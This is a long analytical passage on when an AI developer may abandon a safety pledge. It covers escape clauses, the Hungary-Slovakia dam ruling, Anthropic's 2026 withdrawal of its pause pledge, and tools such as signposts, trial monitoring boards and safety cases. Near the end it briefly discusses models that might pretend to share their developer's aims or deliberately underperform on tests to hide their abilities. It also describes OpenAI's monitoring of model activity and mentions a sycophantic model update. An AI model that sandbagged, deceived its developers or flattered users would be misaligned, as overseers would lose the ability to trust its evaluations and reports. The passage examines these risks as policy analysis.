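The clause works because the manager will pay 15 to avoid a loss of 50 but not to give in to a smaller temptation. If launching a month early is worth 12 to the manager, the tests go ahead. If it is worth 20, the manager invokes the clause every time. The company then pays 15 at every launch and loses the extra 10 at nine out of ten, for an expected cost of 24, which is far worse than having no rule.

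Using the clause should therefore cost more than the temptation is worth but less than 50. Within that range a lower price is better, because the company pays it whenever it has a good reason to depart from the rule. At a price of 40, the expected cost would be 4, only slightly less than under a rule with no exceptions.

The penalty also has to fall on the person who decides. If the company pays the 15 while the manager earns a bonus for launching on time, the clause costs the manager nothing. Making the manager defend the waiver to the board might do more good than charging the company more.

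A reviewer could instead decide which requests are genuine. If the manager always asks for a waiver, and the reviewer grants nine in ten of the genuine requests and one in five of the others, the expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 10, or 2.3. This is worse than the priced clause in the example. But nobody has to know how much the temptation is worth, and review still works when the temptation is very large.

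Expectations can defeat an escape clause too. Suppose the manager incurs a penalty of 15 for waiving the rule. Waiving it is worth 12 if the product team finishes early, but 20 if the team is late and waiting would mean missing the announced date. A team that expects the manager to keep the rule will finish early, and the manager will keep it. A team that expects a waiver will finish late, and the manager will grant one. Because either expectation is self-fulfilling, the same clause can succeed in one company and fail in another.

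Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, point out that stronger commitments are more damaging to break, and that this is a key reason policymakers avoid them. A company may be willing to make a stronger promise with an escape clause than without one.

Much of the penalty for breaking a public pledge is lost trust. In later work Lohmann calls these losses audience costs, and notes that people react strongly to some departures from a commitment and hardly notice others. If a company waives its tests for a minor update and nobody objects, it loses almost no trust. If the public punishes every waiver equally, the penalty may rise above 50, and the company will keep to the rule even when its customers need the new model at once. Audience costs work best when outsiders can tell a good reason from a bad one, so the company has to give them enough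 evidence to judge its reasons.

### Foreseen temptations and unforeseen changes

A company that committed to a month of testing because it expected customers to grow impatient can't cite their impatience as a reason to skip the tests. A change that nobody foresaw is different, because the people who made the commitment never decided that it should hold in those circumstances.

Even then, the company shouldn't assume it is free to launch. If it discovers that the testers' methods cannot detect the most dangerous faults, a premise of the rule has failed, but that is a reason for better tests. If a new law forbids the company to share unreleased models with outsiders, it can have a separate team of its own employees test them. In both cases the original purpose still applies, and the company needs another way to serve it.

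Competitive pressure is harder to classify. Any developer that promises to hold back can predict that a rival may not, and often the promise is meant to resist that pressure. Still, the company may have expected to lose a few weeks' sales, not half its customers. When a resolution burdens only the person who made it, as going without water does, a far heavier burden than they expected can be a good reason to give up. But the testing rule protects outsiders, and the prospect of losing more sales increases the company's temptation to break the rule without making the untested model any safer.

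The company has a better case for dropping its promise if the promise was meant to influence rivals and has failed, because the rivals' behaviour was then a premise of the promise as well as a temptation to break it. But suppose the company thought there was a 40 per cent chance that its rivals would ignore the promise, and still promised without conditions. It accepted that risk in return for more trust than a promise with an exception would have earned, so it would be unfair to claim the exception afterwards.

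A company that regards a rival's refusal to hold back as a reason to stop holding back itself should write that exception into its promise. A defender of the company could fairly object that nobody can list every remote possibility and that a promise full of exceptions would convince no one. But a rival's refusal is one of the first things anyone would think of.

Keeping the company's promise might also now increase the danger to the people it was meant to protect, for instance because a reckless rival is gaining ground. That would be a reason to change the promise, given its purpose, but a rival's launch is not enough evidence that keeping it increases the danger.

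### The dam that Hungary abandoned

In international law, the doctrine of *rebus sic stantibus* ("things standing thus") covers changes in circumstances after a state has made a commitment that others rely on. Under the modern version, Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of what they still have to do. A state can't use the article if the treaty sets a boundary or if the state caused the change by breaching an obligation to another party.

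The leading test of the doctrine is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams, locks and power stations on the Danube. By the spring of 1989 the dam at Gabčíkovo, in Czechoslovakia, was 85 per cent complete. Nagymaros, in Hungary, had dykes but only a temporary structure where the dam would go.

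Hungary had agreed in February 1989 to speed up the work, but public opposition was growing, and in May it suspended construction at Nagymaros. In June it told Czechoslovakia that a committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had found that "we do not have adequate knowledge" of the environmental risks. The committee could not say that the harm was certain, but it considered the risk of building to the original plan unacceptable. In the terms used for the leaked filter test, the committee had undercut the premise that the dams were safe without rebutting it. Hungary abandoned the Nagymaros dam in October 1989 and, in May 1992, gave six days' notice that it would end the treaty. In October 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own side to run the Gabčíkovo plant.

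Hungary argued that the political situation, the project's economic prospects, environmental knowledge and environmental law had all changed since 1977. The International Court of Justice rejected all four arguments, separately and together. It held that the political conditions of 1977 were not an essential basis for a treaty about electricity, flood control and navigation. It accepted that the project might have become less profitable, but not enough to transform what the two countries had to do. The new environmental knowledge and law were not completely unforeseen, and three articles of the treaty already let the parties take them into account. The judges found, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty.

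Hungary also pleaded necessity, a defence that can excuse a state for breaking an obligation when it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but held that uncertainty about the risks could not by itself establish such a danger. It added that Hungary had alternatives, such as treating river water to protect Budapest's supply. Even a successful plea would not have ended the treaty, because the obligations would have resumed once the danger had passed.

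The court ruled against Hungary on the treaty but did not order it to build the dam at Nagymaros. By 1997 the Gabčíkovo plant had been running for nearly five years in a way that made the Nagymaros dam pointless. The court also found that Czechoslovakia had acted unlawfully by diverting the river. It told the two countries to negotiate in good faith about how to achieve the treaty's aims and, unless they agreed otherwise, to compensate each other.

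The court was also unwilling to let one party set aside a treaty that both had largely carried out, at great cost. Czechoslovakia had spent its money in reliance on Hungary's promise, which gave it a claim against Hungary, so this was not the sunk cost fallacy.

### Which treaty conditions fit a company's pledge

The first condition that carries over is that the change was unforeseen. The court applied it strictly, finding that the new environmental science did not qualify because the parties had shown in 1977 that they knew environmental problems might arise, even if they had not predicted the science in detail. By that standard, a developer that pledged to hold back, knowing that rivals might carry on, could not claim a fundamental change when they did.

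A company should also have to show that the circumstance was an essential basis of its pledge. This is stricter than showing that it was a premise, which may be only one reason among several. The condition is harder to apply to companies than to states, because states negotiate a treaty and leave a joint text, whereas a company writes its pledge alone and its audience may value the pledge for other reasons. If the company privately meant to influence rivals but told the public that the pledge protected people from an unsafe model, it should be held to the reason it gave the public.

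Article 62's requirement that obligations be radically transformed fits a pledge less well, because it concerns how much a party still has to do, and a pause can lose its point without becoming more demanding. The requirement fits better when a company has promised to pause until it meets a security standard. If the company expected that to take two months and then learns that nobody can meet the standard, it faces an indefinite pause it never agreed to. A fall in expected profit does not meet the requirement, as Hungary found.

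The rule against relying on one's own breach is easy to apply to a company's pledge. A developer that promised to build a safeguard and then severely underfunded the team can't claim that circumstances made the promise impossible to keep. The exception for boundaries has no counterpart in such a pledge.

The procedure is the part of treaty law that applies least well to a company. The court observed that a state is not the sole judge of whether it meets the conditions for necessity, but a company usually judges its own excuse. Nobody can release a company from a promise to the public the way two states can agree to end a treaty. A company can partly make up for this by giving more than six days' notice, publishing its evidence and letting an outside reviewer question it before the change takes effect.

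The treaty's environmental articles counted against Hungary because it could have used them instead of walking away. Similarly, a company whose pledge contains an escape clause, as Anthropic's did, should normally use that clause before claiming that the whole pledge has lapsed. By analogy with the later ruling on Nagymaros, a company can drop a promised measure that no longer achieves anything, but it must still give the people it reassured another way of achieving the same end.

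These conditions suit commitments to hold back better than commitments to proceed. If a developer has promised customers a model and then finds reason to doubt the model's filter, it could not prove a grave and imminent danger, and it probably foresaw that filters can fail. It should still postpone the release. The customers would then have a claim, which the developer could meet by compensating them, as Hungary offered to compensate Czechoslovakia.

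## Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised in the policy to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise on 24 February 2026, before reaching the levels at which a pause was most likely, and explained that parts of the plan behind the promise had not worked out. The case therefore raises the question of whether a developer may drop a commitment to hold back because it expects the commitment to become unworkable.

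### The pledge and its escape clauses

Anthropic (2023) built the policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Before training one, Anthropic had to make the model's weights hard for criminals to steal. The company committed to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safeguards for the relevant level. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

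The 2023 escape clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent the catastrophe. It would consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify. In a footnote on setting the levels, Anthropic added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

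Anthropic later widened the clause to cover any rival that was passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so putting the world at serious risk. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, concludes that all the policy's commitments were conditional in principle from then on. But the wider clause was in a footnote, and at the front of version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

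Anthropic also delayed specifying its ASL-4 safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in the same month that it released version 2.2 of the policy, which described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but left most details of the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update".

### What version 3.0 changed and kept

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help a team of experts create a biological weapon far worse than any past pandemic, Anthropic now plans to apply its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request. It recommends that the industry go further and secure such models against much stronger attackers, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

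| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Use equally strong interim measures, or else pause or withdraw the model | Assess the risk, publish the reasoning and decide whether to proceed |
| Rivals are less careful | Loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency | May lower the required safeguards | Stricter safeguards depend on what rivals do |
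| Protection from theft by states | Left for a later version | Required at the highest thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |

Anthropic would still delay its work in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. A "highly capable" model is roughly one that can fit two years of recent AI progress into one year.

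Anthropic replaced the general pledge with two kinds of public document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic has to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. The report also covers models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as finding unconventional ways to protect models from the best-equipped attackers. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

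Anthropic withdrew a promise about more dangerous models that it had not yet built. It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, the officer responsible for the policy, an anonymous channel for staff to report breaches, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic continued to revise the policy, bringing version 3.1 into force in April 2026 and reaching version 3.4 by July. After version 3.0, it added a sentence saying that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases beyond the two the policy lists. This obliges the company only to consider a pause. In a firmer change, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must now approve external reviewers and can ask for a review of any Risk Report.

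### The premises Anthropic says failed

On the day the change took effect, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had expected its capability thresholds to build agreement about risk. When a model crossed a threshold, the company would strengthen its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one.

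Anthropic had difficulty determining how much biological risk its models posed. Once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, because someone who can answer test questions about a germ may still be unable to grow it. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

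The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. It acknowledges some progress, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks. But it says the political climate has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and safety has won little support in the US federal government.

The last premise was that Anthropic could meet the higher safeguards by itself. It had met the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost, but it now thinks that those for later levels may be impossible without collective action. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

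The three problems are worse in combination. Uncertainty about a threshold does little harm if the safeguards are practical, because the company can install them as a precaution, as Anthropic did in May 2025. If nobody can build the safeguards, taking the same precaution means stopping work for an unknown length of time over an unconfirmed danger. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

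This account is coherent, but Anthropic's earlier texts partly undermine it. In 2023 the company warned that higher levels might require "research or technical breakthroughs", and its next sentence was the pledge to pause. Anthropic had therefore foreseen that nobody might yet know how to build the necessary safeguards, and it made the pledge for that situation.

### Karnofsky's argument from bad design

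Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, says instead that the change was chiefly about correcting flaws in the policy's design. He considers the lack of regulation old news. Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

What could lead Anthropic to restore the pledge depends on which explanation is right. If Anthropic dropped it because governments and rivals would not act, new laws or an agreement to slow down would be a reason to restore it. If the pledge was badly designed from the start, neither would fix it. Outsiders can check the first explanation more easily, because anyone can see which laws have passed, but only people inside Anthropic know how the policy affected their work.

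Karnofsky argues that a binding rule can commit a company to the wrong priorities. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic put great effort into preventing the theft of model weights, for example by limiting how quickly data could leave its systems. He thinks some of that effort was worthwhile, but worries that the company neglected duller security work that would have helped against many kinds of attack. Staff who find a rule unreasonable may also follow its wording while ignoring its purpose.

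He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, and doubts this would have happened without something like it. The work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, which was easier to get with a public target that leadership supported. The target was ambitious but turned out to be achievable. By contrast, nobody knew how to reach ASL-4, so staff could either gamble on unlikely breakthroughs or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

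Karnofsky says that unreachable targets also distorted the assessment of risk. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within about two years. If the company declared that a model had crossed one, it would have had to slow down or stop, possibly for years. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, though he is not neutral.

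This is his best argument, because a rule that discourages a company from admitting danger can defeat its own purpose. One remedy is to remove the penalty for admitting danger. Another is to have outside assessors decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Karnofsky replies that such reviews are still experimental and that reviewers who are expert, independent and free of ties to Anthropic's staff are hard to find. That is a reason to start small, and Anthropic is running pilots. But version 3.0 requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information.

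Karnofsky also denies that a pause by Anthropic alone would persuade anyone. He expects a long period in which the company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Pausing then, he argues, would make it look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader of a race can propose a draw more credibly than a competitor who has fallen behind. He accepts that a pause by one company might sometimes be right, but doubts that anyone could describe those circumstances well enough in advance to base a binding commitment on them.

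If Karnofsky is right about persuasion, the pledge loses one of its two purposes. The other was to keep Anthropic from endangering people with its own models, which does not depend on persuading anyone else. To dismiss that purpose, he has to rely on the argument that, because of rivals, much of the harm would happen whether or not Anthropic stopped.

### Broken promises and the people who relied on them

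The blogger thezvi presents the case against Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and quotes many of the people involved. He reports that almost nobody thinks Anthropic should have kept the pledge merely because it had made it. Oliver Habryka, one of the most persistent critics, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and says that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he argues that Anthropic should never have published the policy and should now answer for breaking it.

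A pledge that the promiser can revise at will is hardly a pledge, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy with its board's approval. Karnofsky answers that the policy was not revised at will, because the revision took him about a year of effort. But a difficult internal process protects outsiders only if it stops bad changes, and outsiders had no part in it. In 2023 Anthropic had said that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that the central promise would stay.

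thezvi adds that public anger was the only thing that enforced the pledge. Karnofsky regards some of that anger as a problem, because it makes companies afraid to correct their mistakes. Both can be right. If critics punish every revision equally, a company has no reason to prefer an honest correction to a selfish one. If they punish none, it gains trust by making a promise and loses nothing by breaking it.

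The critics have fairly strong evidence that people relied on the pledge. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses had been. When someone complained online that the 2023 policy left the conditions for a pause unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, quoted the pledge and accused them of not having read it. After version 3.0 appeared, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that they would never move.

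Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted by thezvi, says Anthropic benefited from the pledge because its staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that its early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault.

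Thomas disagreed about regulation, saying that the policy was meant to make binding laws more likely by showing that such rules could work. It is hard to settle who is right, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the policy. The harm to recruits is easier to identify, since someone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to pause cannot get back the years they spent there.

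The timing strengthens the complaint. According to Thomas, many employees could see early discussions of a policy like version 3.0 in January 2025. That May, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the pledge still in it. The early discussions were not a decision, and thezvi has confirmation that the board approved version 3.0 only shortly before its release. Still, for more than a year, outsiders relied on a promise that people inside the company knew was in question.

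The critics also say that competition was foreseeable, and some had predicted for years that it would wear down Anthropic's promises. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the company had misjudged how the environment for policy and cooperation would develop. thezvi adds that Anthropic's leaders seldom told the public how urgent the problem was, so they can't treat the lack of political will as something that simply happened to them. This objection is fair because Anthropic cites public indifference as a reason for breaking its word, though one company's speeches would probably not have changed federal policy. Williams and Freund, who are much friendlier to the new policy, similarly argue that if Anthropic thinks only collective action will work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

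### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options, and they prefer the third. It could have kept the pledge and paused when its safeguards fell short, at the risk of falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to understate its own contribution to the danger. Or it could have dropped the pledge, explained why and added other measures.

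Their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative, and they still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also fear that other developers will copy the retreat but not the new reports, and they point out that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work. They became more positive because of the added transparency and because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep. They say that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

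The objection to using the escape clause also applies to version 3.0, because Anthropic can still justify a dangerous model by arguing that rivals would create most of the risk anyway. But the new policy sets stricter requirements for using that argument. Anthropic must publish a comparison with those rivals and describe what it did to encourage regulation, and both its board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if the argument plays a major role in it. Under the old footnote, Anthropic only had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a case to the US government.

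The three options also leave out some compromises, so dropping an unworkable promise did not require Anthropic to choose the replacement it did. Anthropic could have withdrawn the promise to pause training but kept a promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards. That would have let it continue its research, though with less revenue to pay for it. It could also have kept the pledge for the next threshold and withdrawn it only for later ones, whose safeguards it could not yet describe. Williams and Freund suggest smaller additions, such as minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the company deploys any model above a certain level of ability.

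### Whether the failed premises justified the change

A company that says the premises of its pledge have failed should be able to show that the pledge depended on them and that it did not foresee their failure. The table compares Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its pledge with what it wrote before 2026.

| Premise | Had Anthropic stated it? | Had it allowed for failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests would show when a model crossed a threshold | Partly; in 2023 it called such testing a "nascent area of research" | Yes; under version 2.2, if in doubt, it would act as though the model had crossed |
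| Governments would act | Not as a condition of the pledge | No |
| Anthropic could meet the safeguards | Yes; in version 2.2 it called them "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" | Yes, by promising to pause until it met them |
| Rivals would take similar care | Only in the escape clauses | Yes, in the same clauses |

Of its failed premises, Anthropic could most plausibly call the one about governments a surprise, but it never told the public that its promise depended on new laws. It had said it believed the safeguards were achievable. A defender could say that this statement mainly concerned ASL-3, the only higher level that version 2.2 set out in detail, and Anthropic did achieve that. If so, the company had never claimed that it could reach ASL-4 alone, and readers had to guess the premise it now calls false.

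Rivals' carelessness fails the test most clearly. Under the strict doctrine that international courts apply to treaties, a party can't escape an obligation because of a change it foresaw, and Anthropic had foreseen careless rivals and written a clause for them. It did not use the clause, and probably could not have done so honestly, because the clause required a rival to be at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards and to be endangering the world. Anthropic instead changed the rule because of a forecast. In version 3.0 it describes a careful developer stopping while careless ones overtake it, and says that this situation "has not yet arisen".

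Acting on a forecast had an advantage over waiting until a valuable model was ready, when nobody could have told whether Anthropic was correcting a bad rule or protecting its revenue. thezvi gives Anthropic credit for speaking up early. But Anthropic announced the new policy on the day it took effect, so people who had relied on the old one had no chance to object first.

The replacement meets only some of their needs. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can warn regulators, customers and staff that a model is dangerous, which the old policy did not require it to do while carrying on. But people who relied on the pledge wanted Anthropic not to build or release such a model without safeguards, and a report gives them no power to stop it. The change also reversed the default when nobody knows how careful rivals are. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which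 it could relax if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic therefore had good reasons to change its policy, but they were mostly not the kind that release a company from a promise. Karnofsky's explanation is more convincing, and by his account Anthropic made a mistake in making the promise. A company should correct a rule that distorts its judgement. It should also accept that people will trust its next promise less, and do more than publish reports to make up for it.

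### Whether rivals would slow down

In the months after version 3.0, OpenAI paused training more than once and gave up a planned release, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns. These decisions are new evidence about Anthropic's forecast about its rivals, and they disprove the simple claim that a competitive company will never slow down for safety.

Anthropic's argument depends only on the narrower claim that its slowing down would not lead rivals to do the same. OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence on this point, because they followed failures in its own systems and ended once it believed it had fixed them. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training that summer, also for its own reasons. Several companies paused in the same season, but none promised to wait for another.

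The pace of development also became a public debate, with a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and a September essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's history shows that such statements are weak evidence of what a company will do when slowing down is expensive. Sam Altman's pledge that month was more specific, but it concerned access for independent evaluators, not speed, and in thezvi's view OpenAI did not fully keep it.

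Access for evaluators could still matter a great deal to Anthropic's policy, because the second condition for delaying requires strong evidence about competitors' precautions, which developers usually keep secret. Assessors who work inside several companies could supply that evidence. But the condition covers every competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will, so a single careless company could leave Anthropic free to continue. If there are four such competitors, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of having contained the risk, the chance that all four have is only about 41 per cent.

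This is a reason for Anthropic to look at the question again, but it doesn't show that the company was wrong in February, when it could not have known what its rivals would do in the summer. If Anthropic dropped its pledge because it expected to pause alone, it should now ask which rivals would agree to a pause that outsiders could verify, and offer to join them. If it dropped the pledge because the design was bad, the events of 2026 don't change that reason, and it would need to design a better pledge before making another.

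thezvi offered a test of his own in April. If Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself, he would admit in public that he had misjudged it. A halt of several weeks to some of its training is a start, but it falls well short of the general pause that Anthropic had once promised.

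## Setting conditions in advance for stopping and restarting

Anthropic promised to pause until its safeguards were ready, but it had not yet worked out what the safeguards for its most capable models would be. A developer can avoid part of this problem by deciding, when it adopts a plan, which findings would stop the plan and what would allow it to restart. Military planners and medical researchers have done this for decades.

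### Assumption-based planning

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Dewar's 2002 book, *Assumption-Based Planning*, sets out the method. Planners begin by listing the assumptions behind a plan, including those nobody has stated. One way to find them is to search the written plan for "will" and "must", since a sentence such as "the filter will block attacks" often contains an assumption.

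The planners then pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning their failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable, meaning they could plausibly fail during the plan's lifetime. For each one they choose a signpost, which is an event or measurement that would show the assumption weakening. They also plan shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case it fails. OpenAI had a hedge when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, because it could still restore the old version.

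A signpost is useful only if somebody is watching for it and knows what to do when it appears. The finished list for the company with a release two weeks away might look like this. The last row applies if the company has instead committed to a pause.

| Premise | Sign that it is failing | Who watches | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks disguised attacks | It stops fewer than 95 per cent in a fresh test | Testing team | Postpone the release and repair the filter |
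| The test is fair | Test requests turn up in the training data | Data team | Discard the score and retest |
| Staff would notice misuse quickly | They miss a practice attack for over an hour | Security team | Restrict access to a few customers |
| Rivals are pausing too | A rival releases a comparable model | Policy team | Investigate, and stay paused meanwhile |

OpenAI set up such an arrangement after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first sign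 of trouble.

Conditions set in advance can't cover a premise that nobody thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI's staff had no signpost for sycophancy, and their only warning was that a few testers felt uneasy. A company therefore also needs a plan for surprises, such as postponing any step it can't undo until someone outside the project has looked at the evidence.

### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

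Early results from a drug trial may show that the drug is killing people, or that it works so well that doctors should offer it to everyone. Many large trials therefore have a data and safety monitoring board of doctors, statisticians and others with no stake in the result. The board can compare deaths in each group while the doctors treating the patients don't know who is getting the drug. It recommends whether to continue the trial, and the sponsor normally makes the final decision.

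A board that checks the data often enough will eventually see an alarming pattern produced by chance. Researchers commonly treat a difference as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If a board applies that standard at each of five evenly spaced checks, a drug that does nothing has about a 14 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. With ten checks, the chance is about 19 per cent.

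In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed limits that are very strict at first and relax as the data accumulate. The board measures the difference between the groups in standard errors, which reflect how much results vary by chance. The usual limit for a single look is 1.96. For five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming limit at look k is 2.04 × √(5/k).

| Look | Share of the data | Limit in standard errors | Chance of so large a difference at this look if the drug does nothing |
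|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chance of a false alarm across all five looks is 5 per cent. The board gives up little, since its last limit is close to the ordinary one. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets extended the idea to looks at unplanned times.

An AI developer should not copy these limits for every decision. Demanding overwhelming evidence before stopping a risky training run would avoid false alarms but leave people at greater risk of harm from the model. Trial boards often accept weaker evidence to stop a trial for harm than to declare that a drug works. Strict early limits suit news a developer would welcome, such as a first report that a repaired filter works or that rivals have given it a reason to end a pause.

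### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in heart attack survivors. Survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, so it seemed reasonable to expect that suppressing the beats would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to test this. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned those patients to the drug or a placebo.

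In April 1989 the monitoring board recommended stopping two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide. Debra Echt and colleagues reported the deaths in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. Their report followed patients for an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
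| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, as doctors intended, but they caused about one additional death for every 21 patients who took them. The premise that fewer extra heartbeats would mean fewer deaths was false.

The trial continued with only the third drug, moricizine, because it had not shown the same harm. In the second phase, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it. The researchers calculated that they had less than an 8 per cent chance of finding a survival benefit if they finished the trial. They stopped it in 1991 because of these results.

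A filter's test score is also a proxy. A company wants fewer successful attacks, but before release it measures the share of test requests the filter blocks. Medical researchers could check their proxy by counting deaths, whereas a developer can't run a similar experiment on catastrophic misuse. The developer has to infer the harm from the proxy, and it should write down its reasoning where others can challenge it.

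### Safety cases as written records of premises

Safety cases give a developer a way to set these conditions in advance. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. In an example from the paper, the top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe. Beneath it are two dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. For each danger, the supporting claims cover the controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

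In the release example, the claim that the release is safe enough would depend on the claim that the filter blocks attacks. That claim would depend on a test score and on the assumption that the filter had never been exposed to the test. When the testing team finds the leak, it can follow the links upwards and mark every claim that relied on the score. If other evidence supports the claim about the filter, the company may be able to keep its release date. Otherwise, the company has to reopen the case because it no longer justifies the release.

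A record like this also makes it harder for a developer to swap one reason for another unnoticed. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of safety argument. A developer can argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would prevent one, that the model is trustworthy although it could cause one, or, for much more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers judge it safe. If a developer relied on the first argument and its model proves capable of causing a catastrophe, it needs a new argument with its own evidence.

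In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model, assuming its developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or that it could deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities. If a model might be hiding its abilities, a low score on a test of dangerous abilities is not reassuring by itself.

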